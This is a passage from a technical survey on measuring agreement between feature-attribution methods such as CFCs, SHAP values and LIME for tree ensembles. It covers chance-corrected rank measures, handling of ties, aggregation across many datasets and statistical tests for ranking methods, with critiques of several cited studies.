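RBO is the most misleading measure here. A ranking and its exact reverse score 0.51, because any two rankings of the same six features must overlap more as more of each list is compared from the top. A score of 0.75 is only a little above the average for random rankings, though it looks like strong agreement.

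#### Short rankings

Random rankings of a few features often have a high rho, even though their average rho is zero. With three features, rho can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Three of the six possible orders give at least 0.5, so random rankings reach a threshold of 0.5 half the time. With four features, they reach it in 5 of 24 orders, or 21% of the time. The standard deviation of rho for random rankings of d features is 1/√(d − 1), which is 0.71 for three features, 0.45 for six and 0.14 for 50. The rho of 0.66 in the example is fairly weak evidence of real agreement, since random rankings of six features reach it about 9% of the time. With 50 features, the same rho would be very strong evidence that the rankings are related.

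A high threshold for agreement can be too strict when there are few features. Vigna mentions a convention from search engine research that treats two rankings as equivalent if their Kendall's tau is above 0.9. With six features, swapping one pair of neighbours lowers tau to 13/15, or 0.87, so only identical rankings would pass.

These probabilities can show that two methods are not ranking features at random, but CFCs and SHAP values should easily pass that test because they use the same trees. Hwang and colleagues use a more demanding reference, the Mallows model, which makes random changes to a shared ranking, to estimate how far apart two noisy copies of it would be. This distance depends on how much noise the model adds, so they computed it for a range of noise levels.

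#### Top-k lists and the 11-feature case

If two methods pick their top k features at random from d, they share k²/d features on average, so the average feature agreement is k/d. When k is more than half of d, the lists must share at least 2k − d features, because there aren't enough features to fill two separate lists.

Ayad and colleagues compared the ten most important features on four real datasets. For Adult Income, a census dataset from which they used 11 features, they report that CFCs and TreeSHAP had the same top ten and that most other pairs of methods shared 90%. A top ten drawn from 11 features leaves out only one, so any two methods share at least nine. That makes 90% the lowest possible score, and random rankings would average 91%. The identical top tens of CFCs and TreeSHAP show only that they agreed on the least important feature, which would happen by chance one time in 11.

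| Dataset | Features | k | Lowest possible overlap | Random average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (Ayad and colleagues) | 11 | 10 | 90% | 91% |
| Heart Diagnosis (Ayad and colleagues) | 13 | 10 | 70% | 77% |
| German Credit Risk (Ayad and colleagues) | 23 | 10 | 0% | 43% |
| Cervical Cancer (Ayad and colleagues) | 35 | 10 | 0% | 29% |
| COMPAS, recidivism (Krishna and colleagues) | 7 | 5 | 60% | 71% |

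The result for the heart data is more informative. CFCs and the SHAP methods again had the same top ten features, but with 13 features there are 286 possible top tens, so a match by chance is unlikely.

The random average also affects any study that uses the same k for every dataset. Top-3 agreement is always perfect in a dataset with three features or fewer, like 69 of those used by Doumard and colleagues. Setting k to a fixed share of the features, such as a quarter, keeps the random average about the same across datasets, but gives very short lists when there are few features. Keeping k at or below half of d also allows the overlap to fall to zero.

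#### Correcting for chance

Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, gives a general way to correct an agreement score:

corrected score = (observed − expected by chance) / (maximum − expected by chance)

Identical lists score 1, and random lists score 0 on average. For two lists of k features that share r of them, this becomes:

Kuncheva's index = (r × d − k²) / [k × (d − k)]

For the top three features in the recidivism example, Kuncheva's index is (12 − 9)/9, or 0.33. In Kuncheva's own example, two lists of three also share two features, but there are 10 features to choose from, so the index is (20 − 9)/21, or 0.52. The index is higher because the same overlap is less likely to happen by chance when there are more features. Two random lists of three share at least two features half the time when there are six to choose from and 18% of the time when there are 10.

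The correction reverses the comparison between Ayad and colleagues' datasets. On Adult Income, an overlap of 90% gives an index of (99 − 100)/10, or −0.1. On German Credit Risk, LIME and the SHAP methods shared only six of their top ten features, but the index is (138 − 100)/130, or 0.29, which indicates stronger agreement.

Kuncheva also generated ten random sequences of features and compared them as the lists grew longer. Only Kuncheva's corrected index stayed near zero at every length, while the Jaccard index rose steadily. According to *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024), these two indices appear to be the most widely accepted measures of overlap between such lists. Kuncheva's test is a good reason to prefer the corrected index when datasets have different numbers of features.

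Kuncheva's index is undefined when k equals d, and it requires lists of equal length. *A novel evaluation methodology for supervised Feature Ranking algorithms* (2022) names five properties that a stability measure should have. Kuncheva asked for three: the score should rise with the overlap, have fixed bounds and allow for chance. Later researchers added that it should always be defined, and that it should reach its maximum only when all the lists are identical. *Measuring the Stability of Feature Selection* finds that the Pearson correlation has all the necessary properties. The correlation is between two columns, one per method, that mark each feature 1 if it is in the method's list and 0 if not. When the lists have equal lengths, the result equals Kuncheva's index.

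The general formula also converts pairwise rank agreement to tau and, for two methods, W to rho. For RBO with p = 5/6, the corrected score in the example is (0.755 − 0.665)/(1 − 0.665), or 0.27, much lower than the raw 0.755.

A chance-corrected agreement score depends on how it models chance. For top-k lists from more than two rankings, Spieker and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which has the same form as Kuncheva's formula. The standard version calculates expected agreement from how often the raters use each category, and with two lists it equals Kuncheva's index. But Spieker and colleagues cite a version that treats "in the top k" and "not in the top k" as equally likely, so the expected agreement is always one half. Under this version, two models that each picked one top feature at random out of 42 would score 0.91 on average, because they would agree that about 40 features are not the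 top one. If Spieker and colleagues used this version, the kappas of 0.6 to 0.9 that they report for the boosted models' leading features are hard to tell from chance at small k.

### Ties and zero attributions

Ties are common in explanations of tree ensembles because features that the model never uses all get zero. CFCs also assign zero to features that a case's paths never split on. These additional zeros are common with a few shallow trees and rare with hundreds of deep ones.

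Software that sorts features has to put tied ones in some order, often the order of the columns. To show the effect, we can add four features that neither model uses to the recidivism example. Each list then has five features with zero weight: the four new ones, plus race for XGBoost and juvenile felonies for logistic regression. The scores below are all for the same two explanations.

| Treatment of the zeros | Rho | Tau |
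|---|---|---|
| Drop the features that are zero in both lists | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Give tied features their average rank; use tau-b | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Column order, with the four unused columns after the others | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Column order, with the four unused columns before the others | 0.59 | 0.47 |

Moving four irrelevant columns from one side of the table to the other changes rho by more than 0.3. When they come last, both rankings put them in the same places, which looks like agreement. Corsi and Urbano found the same effect in search results, where breaking ties by document number inflated RBO. Breaking ties by document number instead of at random changed the score in the second decimal place or more in 10% of real cases and 66% of synthetic ones.

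Each measure needs its own treatment of ties. For rho, tied features should each get the average of the ranks they occupy. Rho should then be computed as the Pearson correlation of those ranks, because the shortcut formula with squared differences is exact only without ties. In the ten-feature example, the shortcut would give 0.81 instead of 0.78.

For Kendall's tau there are two versions. Both leave tied pairs out of the numerator, so a pair that is tied in either list counts as neither concordant nor discordant. Tau-a still divides by all pairs, which makes it the average result of breaking the ties at random. Tau-b adjusts the denominator:

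tau-b = (concordant − discordant) / √(pairs untied in list 1 × pairs untied in list 2)

In the ten-feature example there are 27 concordant and 4 discordant pairs, and 35 of the 45 pairs are untied in each list. Tau-b is 23/35, or 0.66, and tau-a is 23/45, or 0.51. Two identical lists with five zeros each would have a tau-b of 1 but a tau-a of only 0.78. If only one list has ties, neither version can reach 1. This is appropriate when comparing CFCs with SHAP values, because one method gives two features different importance and the other gives them the same importance. Tau-b is undefined when every feature in a list is tied. Vigna's weighted tau adjusts for ties as tau-b does.

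Kendall's W is also too low when features are tied, unless the formula corrects for ties. Without the correction, two identical lists of ten features, each with five zeros, give a W of 0.88. For m lists of d features, the correction subtracts m × (t³ − t) from the denominator m² × (d³ − d) for each group of t tied features in each list, which raises W to 1 in this example.

Pairwise rank agreement, as Krishna and colleagues define it, can depend on column order when features are tied. For each method and pair of features, it records 1 if the feature in the earlier column is more important and 0 otherwise, so it treats a tie as if the later feature were more important. If one method ties income and debt and the other ranks debt higher, the pair counts as agreement when income's column comes first and as disagreement when debt's does. Leaving out pairs that are tied in either list removes this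 dependence.

When fewer than k features have nonzero attributions, features with zero attribution have to fill the rest of the top-k list. If a case has two features with nonzero CFCs, the third place in its top three goes to whichever unused feature the software puts first. It is better to use the shorter list and report the number of missing places, or else to reduce k for that case. For sign agreement, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats zero as a third sign, so two zeros match, but a zero and a tiny negative attribution do not. An arbitrarily chosen zero-attribution feature that appears in both top-k lists can therefore raise the sign agreement.

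For RBO, Corsi and Urbano describe three ways to handle ties. The original version puts all the tied features at the highest rank of their group. The second averages over every possible order of the tied features. If three features are tied for ranks 4 to 6, each counts as one third of a member of the top four, two thirds of a member of the top five and a full member of the top six. With c as this partial membership at depth k, the agreement is the sum of c₁ × c₂ over all features, divided by k. The third version keeps the same numerator and replaces k with a term that reflects how much order each list really contains:

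agreement at k = the sum of c₁ × c₂ / √(the sum of c₁² × the sum of c₂²)

The second version is the equivalent of tau-a, designed for comparing a list with a trusted reference. The third is the equivalent of tau-b, designed for two lists of equal standing, so it suits a comparison of CFCs with SHAP values unless the question is how well CFCs reproduce SHAP.

Tau-a and tau-b are based on the view that a tie means the order is unknown, which also helps with near-ties. Software will rank an attribution of 0.0501 above one of 0.0500, although the difference wouldn't matter to a reader. Rounding attributions to the smallest amount that matters to a user, such as one percentage point, turns such pairs into ties, which tau-b leaves out of the count. Each comparison should drop the features that round to zero under both methods for that case and report the number of remaining features next to the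 score, because that number determines how much agreement chance alone would produce.

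## Combining results across many datasets

A comparison on 164 datasets produces thousands of agreement scores, one for each feature or each case. The overall result depends on what the analyst counts as one observation, and the same scores can average 0.96 under one choice and 0.64 under another.

### The unit of analysis

Suppose a benchmark has ten datasets. Nine have 5 features each, with per-feature correlations that average 0.60. The tenth has 955 features, with correlations that average 0.98. Pooling all 1,000 correlations gives a mean of (45 × 0.60 + 955 × 0.98) / 1,000, or 0.96. Averaging within each dataset first, then across datasets, gives (9 × 0.60 + 0.98) / 10, or 0.64.

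Both calculations are correct. The pooled mean describes a feature drawn at random from the collection, which comes from the tenth dataset 95.5% of the time. The mean over datasets describes a dataset drawn at random, so it is the relevant figure for a user who wants to know whether two methods will agree on a new dataset.

Loecher and Qi weight each feature equally in their main comparison, so the widest PMLB dataset, with 1,000 features, has as much weight in their plot as 200 datasets with five features each. Readers can't tell from the plot whether the low correlations come from two wide datasets or forty narrow ones. In a second test, of whether importance scores track predictive power, they calculated one coefficient per dataset, which gives every dataset equal weight.

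Pooling over cases has the same effect, except that the longest table dominates instead of the widest.

### Why thousands of comparisons can be a small sample

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, argues that in studies of accuracy the sample size is the number of datasets, regardless of how many cases or training runs each one has, because the variation that matters is between datasets.

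The March 2026 study by Thackshanaramana shows how large the difference can be. It reports 93,510 comparisons between the explanations of different models. They come from 24 datasets, three random seeds and five models, which form ten pairs. The comparisons depend on one another in three ways:

- Each model belongs to four of the ten pairs. If XGBoost's explanation of a case is unusual, it lowers four scores at once.
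- All cases in a test set share the same fitted models. If two models divide the credit between two related columns differently, they do so for nearly every case.
- The three seeds split the same data in different ways, so the training sets overlap heavily.

If every case in a dataset had the same correlation, 4,000 cases would contain no more information than one. In real datasets the information in different cases overlaps only partly, and the remedies below differ in how they measure that overlap.

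### Three remedies

#### One summary per dataset

The simplest remedy is to reduce each dataset to one number before combining anything. A study with several seeds, classes and features should average over features for each class and seed, then over classes, then over seeds. This number can also be a median, or the share of cases in which the main reason changes. All later calculations use only these numbers, so 24 datasets give a sample of 24.

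#### Resampling whole datasets

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing a new sample from the data with replacement, recalculating the result, and repeating this thousands of times. Each draw must be a whole dataset. In the ten-dataset example, each new sample has ten datasets, some repeated and others missing.

The wide dataset is missing from 35% of these samples, and the pooled mean in those samples is 0.60. In all the others it is at least 0.96. The mean over datasets varies much less, with 95% of its values between 0.60 and 0.71. Resampling the 1,000 features instead would make the pooled mean appear to be 0.96 with a margin of only about 0.005, which doesn't reflect the result's dependence on a single dataset.

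Related datasets should be drawn together, so a sample should include all six "mfeat" datasets or none of them.

#### A random effect for each dataset

The third remedy is a statistical model that splits each score into parts:

score = overall mean + dataset effect + remainder

The dataset effect is one number shared by all scores from the same dataset, and the model estimates how much it varies. Call that variance B (between datasets) and the variance of the remainder W (within datasets). With D datasets and n scores in total, spread evenly, the standard error of the overall mean is:

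standard error = √(B / D + W / n)

More cases or features shrink only the second term. The first term shrinks only with more datasets.

Thackshanaramana fitted such a model and reported B = 0.074 and W = 0.045, so 62% of the variance lies between datasets. The standard error of the mean correlation is √(0.074 / 24 + 0.045 / 93,510), or 0.056, and the 93,510 comparisons carry about as much information on the overall mean as 39 independent ones. The mean correlation of 0.572 has a margin of error of about 0.11. Treating all the comparisons as independent would give a margin of 0.002.

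These two variances add up to more than the total variance in the pooled scores (0.293², or 0.086). Datasets with few cases could explain this, because they count fully towards B but have little weight in the pool. Subtracting W and the effect of model type from 0.086 leaves about 0.025 for B, which gives a margin of 0.06. Even this smaller margin is about 30 times the margin for independent comparisons.

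A random effect also handles datasets of unequal size by weighting each one by 1 / (B + W / number of scores). A dataset with many features therefore counts slightly more than one with few, but cannot dominate the mean. With the two variances above, the weighted mean in the ten-dataset example is 0.64.

A model that compares two groups of scores needs a random dataset effect on the gap between the groups as well as one on the overall level, because the gap can also vary from dataset to dataset. A simpler alternative is to calculate the gap in each dataset and analyse those gaps.

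### When to report the whole distribution

In the ten-dataset example, nine datasets have an agreement of 0.60 and one has 0.98, so no dataset is near the mean of 0.64. A plot of each dataset's agreement against its number of features would show this pattern.

A mean is enough when the scores cluster around it and the question is about typical behaviour, such as which of two approximations to use by default. The distribution matters more when someone wants to replace one method with another everywhere. A bank that switches from SHAP values to CFCs could get poor results on its own data even if the average over other datasets is high. For such decisions, a study should report the median, the scores of the lowest 5% or 10% of datasets, and the names of the worst datasets with their number of features, class balance and model accuracy, so that readers can judge whether their own data resemble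 them.

The worst score alone is a poor summary because it tends to fall as a study adds datasets. The share of datasets that score below a limit does not have this problem. Even if no dataset in the study falls below the limit, the true share may be above zero. At the usual 95% confidence level, it could plausibly be as high as 12% with 24 datasets and 1.8% with 164. Both figures assume that the datasets are independent draws from the kind of data the reader has.

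### A yardstick: the same method on different models

A correlation of 0.9 between CFCs and SHAP values is easier to interpret next to differences that users already accept without noticing, such as those that come from the choice of model. Thackshanaramana applied SHAP to five models with default settings. Four were tree ensembles (random forest and the boosting libraries XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), and the fifth was logistic regression, a linear model. Their average accuracies were close, from 0.792 for logistic regression to 0.827 for XGBoost.

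For the held-out cases on which all five models agreed, the study calculated Spearman's rho between each pair of models' SHAP values, case by case. The average rho for each pair was:

| | LightGBM | CatBoost | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.734 | 0.712 | 0.612 | 0.425 |
| LightGBM | | 0.721 | 0.587 | 0.415 |
| CatBoost | | | 0.595 | 0.412 |
| Random forest | | | | 0.398 |

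Over all cases, the mean is 0.676 for pairs of tree models and 0.415 for pairs of a tree model and logistic regression. The six tree pairs in the table average 0.660, which should match the 0.676 because every pair has the same number of comparisons. The paper does not explain the difference, which is too small to affect its conclusions.

The number of comparisons is also lower than the described procedure would give. The 24 datasets have about 102,000 cases, so a fifth of them over three seeds gives about 61,000 combinations of case and seed. The five models agreed on 68% of cases on average, but the study has only 9,351 combinations. Thackshanaramana probably explained a sample from the larger datasets. That would be sensible, since the bank-marketing data alone contain 44% of all cases, but the paper doesn't mention it.

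#### What survives the dependence between comparisons

Thackshanaramana reports a gap of 0.261 between the two kinds of pair, with a 95% interval of 0.257 to 0.265. This interval is far too narrow, because its width is almost exactly what 93,510 independent comparisons would produce, and these comparisons are not independent. The study's random-effects model doesn't solve this, because it lets the overall level vary between datasets but not the gap.

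The direction of the gap is much more certain than its size. The gap was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 datasets. If each dataset were equally likely to favour either kind of pair, a result at least this lopsided would occur about three times in a million. The size varies even within the paper, where the average correlation between tree and linear models is 0.415 in the main study, 0.525 in a comparison that adds neural networks, and 0.369 in a test on 20 datasets.

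Several other results put the gap in context:

- Six linear models agreed with one another at 0.76 to 0.83 and with the tree models at 0.39 to 0.47, so the gap does not come from a quirk of logistic regression.
- For datasets with more than 50 features, the average between tree and linear models was only 0.287.
- In 76.8% of pairs, the two models differed on at least one of the top three features, and in 8.0% they shared none.
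- With LIME instead of SHAP, on five datasets, tree models agreed with one another at 0.658 and with linear models at 0.580. The gap was 0.078, less than a third of the gap with SHAP.

The 76.8% figure is less bad than it sounds, because swapping the third and fourth features counts as a difference even if their attributions are nearly equal.

The study also used two versions of SHAP, TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP with 1,000 samples for logistic regression. Part of the gap between tree and linear models may therefore come from differences in software, sampling noise or the treatment of unknown features. The pairs of tree models do not have this problem, so they are the better benchmark.

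#### The theoretical argument

Thackshanaramana also argues that the gap will not disappear with more data. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and the average, so it cannot depend on other features. In a tree model that has learned an interaction, a feature's SHAP value does depend on other features. If the true relationship contains an interaction, the two kinds of model will therefore rank the features differently for some cases.

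The argument also depends on a weaker step, that two tree models with the same predictions have the same SHAP values. In the study, "the same prediction" means the same class. Two models that give probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 both predict yes, but their attributions have to add up to different totals. Path-dependent TreeSHAP can also rank features differently for two trees that compute an identical function, as an earlier example showed. The average of 0.676 between tree models is well below 1.

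#### The test with identical splits

Thackshanaramana calls the test with two XGBoost seeds, described earlier, the paper's central empirical result. On identical training data from 20 datasets, the correlation was 1.000 between the two XGBoost models and 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression.

According to the XGBoost parameter documentation, the seed has no effect under the default settings. The fraction of cases sampled and the three fractions of features sampled are all 1, and the dropout rate, which controls the random removal of trees, is 0. The two models are therefore identical, and the test compared each explanation with itself.

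This also inflates the reported effect size of 2.78, which is the gap of 0.631 divided by a standard deviation averaged over the two groups. The XGBoost pairs have a standard deviation of zero, which lowers that average. Dividing by the other group's standard deviation of 0.321 gives 1.97.

The test shows that TreeSHAP and XGBoost are reproducible, but it gives little information about training variance. The paper's results on neural networks, which start from random weights, show that this variance can be large. Pairs of networks had an average correlation of 0.552, only slightly above the 0.525 between tree and linear models.

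#### Using the yardstick

The tree pairs give a rough scale for comparing two methods on one model. If CFCs and SHAP values for the same random forest have an average per-case rho of 0.95, changing the method alters the ranking far less than replacing the forest with XGBoost, which gives 0.612. If the average is 0.65, the two changes alter the ranking by about the same amount.

The comparison is valid only if both results use the same measure, so a per-feature Pearson correlation of 0.95 can't be compared with a per-case rho of 0.612. The data should match too, because the 0.612 comes from cases on which five models agreed. The best reference value is one that the researcher computes alongside the main result, by fitting both kinds of model to each dataset in the study.

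### Baselines: repetition and chance

To interpret how well two methods agree, we need a ceiling and a floor. The ceiling is how well a method agrees with itself when something that shouldn't matter changes, and the floor is how well two methods would agree if they had no real similarity.

#### Agreement of a method with itself

There are two ways to repeat an explanation. The first keeps the model and changes the explainer's seed. CFCs and exact TreeSHAP always give identical results, so this ceiling is 1 for them and lower for LIME and KernelSHAP. The second refits the model with a new seed or training sample and explains the same cases again. This applies to every method, provided that the model's training uses randomness.

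Hwang and colleagues varied both the model seed and the explainer seed for versions of SHAP that use sampling, with five runs of each kind. On two small datasets, with 392 and 988 cases, new model seeds generally caused more disagreement than new explainer seeds. On two datasets with about 45,000 cases, the reverse was true. Their XGBoost models came from a search over settings that sampled either 80% or 100% of the cases per tree, so a new seed could affect the final model only through the 80% settings.

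The variation can change which feature ranks first. On the credit dataset with 10 features, two explanations of the same neural network had different top features in 42.9% of comparisons with a random background sample of 100 cases. A method designed to choose a more representative background reduced this to 32.0%. Hwang and colleagues point out that the ten pairs formed from five runs are not independent, as is also true of pairs of models.

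Agreement between runs does not guarantee that a method's explanations are close to those computed with the full data. Compressed backgrounds varied little between runs, while random backgrounds varied more. However, compressed backgrounds changed a decision tree's top three features by more than the threshold in 89% of comparisons with the full data, compared with 6% for random backgrounds.

The most useful baseline for comparing CFCs with SHAP values is the agreement between the SHAP values of two forests that differ only in their seed. If that agreement is 0.93, and CFCs agree with SHAP values at 0.97 on one forest, the choice of method matters less than the seed. If the figures are 0.99 and 0.90, the method matters more.

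#### Agreement by chance

The lowest floor is the agreement expected between unrelated rankings, which the chance corrections for rank measures already use. Two explanations of the same model should easily exceed it. A stricter floor comes from using the global importance ranking of the features for every case. If this fixed ranking has an average rho of 0.85 with the SHAP rankings of individual cases, a rho of 0.88 for CFCs means that they add little local information. The researcher can calculate this floor from the SHAP table alone.

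### Thresholds

Studies often classify scores using a threshold, most commonly chosen because the number looks natural. Thackshanaramana treats a rho below 0.5 as substantial disagreement, on the grounds that the rankings are then more dissimilar than similar. But rankings are more dissimilar than similar only when rho is below zero. In a long list with roughly bell-shaped scores, two rankings with a rho of 0.5 put about two thirds of all pairs of features in the same order.

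The share of comparisons in the study that count as disagreement depends heavily on the chosen threshold, rising from 18.0% at 0.3 to 35.4% at 0.5 and 57.7% at 0.7. A given threshold is also harder to reach by chance in datasets with many features than in those with few, so using one value for all datasets ignores the difference between the banknote data, with 4 features, and the CNAE-9 text data, with 856.

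The paper gives a margin of 0.31 for the average rate of 35.4%. This margin must describe the spread between the 24 datasets. If it were the uncertainty of their average, the rates in individual datasets would need a standard deviation above 0.7, which is impossible for numbers between 0 and 1. If the margin is the standard deviation between datasets, the average rate is uncertain by about 13 percentage points.

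Thackshanaramana also proposes a reliability score for each case, which is the average rho over all pairs of models. Explanations scoring above 0.7 had an 89.2% chance of agreeing with a fifth model that the score had not used, and those scoring below 0.5 had a 34.1% chance. Reporting these percentages is better than giving a bare threshold, because they tie the score to something a user would care about. But the cutoffs come from the same datasets as the percentages, and Thackshanaramana warns that they may not carry over to other data.

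Hwang and colleagues instead took their thresholds from their random references. For rankings, they used the smallest average distance between noisy copies over the range of noise levels. Unlike a fixed 0.5, this threshold adapts to the number of features. However, they chose the range because its centre roughly matched the variation they had observed, so the thresholds depend partly on the data they are used to judge. They also acknowledge that the thresholds' false alarm rate is unknown.

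A threshold is easier to defend when it is based on how the explanation will be used or on a measured ceiling for agreement. A lender might decide that the main reason for a refusal should change in no more than 1 case in 100. A researcher might require CFCs to agree with SHAP values at least as well as the SHAP values of two refitted forests agree with each other. In either case, the study should set the threshold in advance and also report results for stricter and looser thresholds.

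### How many datasets are enough

The number of datasets a study needs depends on what it is meant to establish. To estimate an average agreement score to within 0.05 on either side, the standard error formula gives about 114 datasets if the variance between datasets is 0.074, as Thackshanaramana reports. With the lower variance estimate of 0.025, it gives about 38.

A comparison between methods needs a different calculation. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 tables that contain text, includes a theory of how well two independent benchmarks agree on a ranking. It concerns the accuracy of prediction models, but the mathematics applies to any score averaged over datasets. Let Δ be the true average difference between two methods, and ν the standard deviation of that difference from one dataset to the next. With N datasets drawn at random, the chance that the benchmark puts the two methods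 in the right order is:

p = Φ(√N × Δ / ν)

Φ(x) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x. A second, independent benchmark of the same size gives the same order with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is lower than p because either benchmark can give the wrong order.

For example, suppose one approximation has an average agreement of 0.95 with exact SHAP values and another has 0.93, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.10 across datasets. Then Δ / ν is 0.2.

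| Datasets | Chance of the right order | Chance that two benchmarks agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 24 | 84% | 73% |
| 68 | 95% | 91% |
| 164 | 99% | 99% |

Halving the difference to 0.01 quadruples the number of datasets needed to get the right order 95% of the time, from 68 to about 270. The consistency of the difference matters as much as its size. A method that trails by 0.20 on average, but does very well on some datasets and very badly on others, can be harder to rank reliably than one that always trails by 0.05.

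To rank many methods, *STRABLE* averages these probabilities over all pairs of methods. Rankings from two separate halves of its tables, with 54 each, had a Kendall's tau of about 0.86, so they ordered 7% of the pairs differently. The fitted curve gives a tau of about 0.90 between two benchmarks of 108 tables. A benchmark's ranking agrees more closely with the true ranking than with another benchmark's, because the true ranking is not subject to chance. The estimated tau with the true ranking is 0.86 for 27 tables, 0.90 for 54 and 0.93 for 108. Most of the remaining errors are in pairs of nearly tied methods. Finding only the best method takes no more datasets than settling the whole ranking, and often far fewer.

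All these numbers depend on the assumption that the datasets are independent draws from one population. *STRABLE* also shows how rankings can differ when that assumption fails. The ranking on its six food tables had a tau of only 0.27 with the ranking on all 108, lower than for random sets of six. The rankings on tables with the longest and the shortest text were almost unrelated, with a tau of 0.09. Adding datasets of one kind makes the ranking for that kind more stable, but doesn't establish the ranking for another kind. Rankings of explanation methods could differ in the same way between narrow and wide tables, so a study should include enough datasets in each group it draws conclusions about.

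### Tests for ranking methods

A study may measure which of several approximations, such as CFCs, LIME and Banzhaf values, comes closest to exact SHAP values. Each approximation then has one score per dataset, so the tests researchers use to compare classifiers apply directly.

#### Two methods

Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two methods. The test takes the difference between their scores on each dataset, ranks the differences by absolute size, and adds up the ranks of the datasets each method won. In an example comparing two versions of a decision tree program on 14 datasets, the sums are 93 and 12. The difference is significant at the 5% level, which requires the smaller sum to be 21 or less.

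The more familiar t-test compares average differences. Demšar objects that one extreme dataset can dominate the result, that the test needs about 30 datasets unless the differences follow a bell curve, and that scores from different problems may not be comparable. The last objection applies to agreement scores too, because a gap of 0.05 in rho means something different with 5 features than with 500.

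#### Three or more methods

The Friedman test ranks the methods within each dataset and asks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance. *Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases* (2022) sets out the formulas. For k methods, N datasets and average ranks R:

χ² = 12N / [k(k + 1)] × [the sum of R² − k(k + 1)² / 4]

F = (N − 1)χ² / [N(k − 1) − χ²]

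Iman and Davenport's version of the Friedman test is less conservative than the χ² version. Suppose three approximations have average ranks of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 over 24 datasets. The sum of the squared ranks is 12.5, so χ² is 24 × 0.5 = 12 and F is 276 / 36 = 7.7. If the approximations were equally good, an F this large would occur about once in 750 studies. Kendall's W, which measures how much the datasets agree on the order, is χ² / (N(k − 1)) = 12 / 48 = 0.25. The result is highly significant even though the datasets agree only weakly.

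The Friedman test shows only that some difference exists. A follow-up test has to find out which methods differ. The Nemenyi test, which Demšar proposed for this purpose, calls two methods different if their average ranks are further apart than a critical difference:

critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

The constant q is 2.343 for three methods at the 5% level, which gives a critical difference of 0.68 in the example. The first and third methods differ significantly, but the second doesn't differ significantly from either.

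#### The trouble with average ranks

A method's average rank depends on which other methods are in the study. Suppose method A beats method B on three datasets out of five, so their average ranks are 1.4 and 1.6. A third method, C, comes last on those three datasets and between B and A on the other two. A's average rank is now 1.8 and B's is still 1.6, so B moves ahead although neither method's results have changed.

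Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, found the same thing in real results on 108 datasets. When they swapped one weak classifier for another, two of the remaining classifiers changed places, and the difference between them went from not significant to significant. Adding a deliberately weakened copy of a classifier had a similar effect. A comparison of explanation methods is just as vulnerable, since it can easily include several versions of SHAP.

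One solution is a table that compares methods in pairs and shows the size of the differences as well as the number of wins. For explanation methods, each cell could hold the median difference in agreement, the number of datasets on which each method came closer to SHAP, and the Wilcoxon result. These values don't change when a study adds another method.

Running many tests raises the chance of a false positive, and the usual corrections make each test stricter as the number of tests grows. The Holm correction, for example, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. This brings back some dependence on the other methods, so a study should report the uncorrected values as well. The number of tests also depends on the question. With six methods, comparing each with a single reference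 takes five tests, and comparing all pairs takes 15. *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”* (García and Herrera, 2008) extends the procedures to all pairs. If the question is only how well the other methods reproduce SHAP values, the five planned comparisons are enough, and each has a better chance of detecting a real difference.

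## What the large comparisons found

Loecher and Qi found that CFCs and SHAP values were nearly identical, while Krishna and colleagues found that popular explanation methods often disagree. Both findings can be right, because CFCs and SHAP values come from the same trees, whereas the methods Krishna and colleagues compared had little in common except the model they explained. The comparisons below run from the most similar methods to the least similar.

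| Methods compared | What they share | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs and SHAP values | the trees and, usually, the stored training averages | one feature order or all of them |
| Banzhaf and Shapley values | the value function and every set of features | the weight of each set |
| Different versions of Shapley values | the formula | unknown features, background data, sampling |
| SHAP values and LIME | the model's outputs | the quantity they measure |
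| Gradient methods and the rest | the model | nearly everything else |

### CFCs and SHAP values on 164 datasets

Loecher and Qi found that the per-feature correlations between CFCs and SHAP values clustered close to 1 on the 164 datasets, for both random forests and XGBoost models. They plotted these correlations with and without the 80% importance filter. The two methods' global scores were also nearly interchangeable in a separate test that retrained models on subsets of features.

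Their one detailed example is a random forest that predicts the solvency of 52 Japanese firms from nine financial measures. They plotted CFCs against SHAP values for each measure, starting with earnings relative to total assets, the most important by SHAP, and fitted a straight line to each plot. The lines fitted well, but the example covers only one small dataset.

For the other datasets, Loecher and Qi give only density plots, with no summary table, median correlation, share of features below 0.9, or list of the datasets with the worst agreement. The plots show that most correlations are high, but not how often low ones occur.

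In their 2021 abstract, Loecher and Qi claim extremely high similarity only for random forests, although the paper also reports very strong correlations for XGBoost. A 2022 version, with Lai as a third author, extends the abstract's claim to boosted trees. Lai groups both kinds of model as "randomized tree ensembles". Boosted trees are randomized only when the user turns on random sampling, so randomization can't explain why the methods agreed on XGBoost models with default settings. Shallow trees may be part of the reason.

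The study was unusually broad for its time. Later comparisons of CFCs with SHAP values have covered only a few datasets, but they mostly support the result for random forests. Sutera and colleagues found correlations close to 1 within single cases on two digit-recognition problems. On heart data from 303 patients, Ayad and colleagues found that CFCs and KernelSHAP had the same top ten features in the same order. This probably refers to the overall ranking, since an exact match for every patient would be surprising.

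Loecher and Qi compared the methods' scores one feature at a time across observations, so the correlations can be high even when the methods disagree about which feature matters most for a prediction. The theorems that explain the agreement apply to highly randomized forests, not to boosted trees. For XGBoost, the only evidence is the plots from 164 mostly small datasets, so users should check the agreement on their own data.

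### Banzhaf and Shapley values

The Banzhaf value gives every set of features the same weight:

Banzhaf value of feature i = (1 / 2^(M − 1)) × the sum of [v(S and i) − v(S)], over all sets S that leave out i

The Shapley formula instead gives every set size the same total weight. The two values are identical with one or two features and can differ with more only if at least three features interact.

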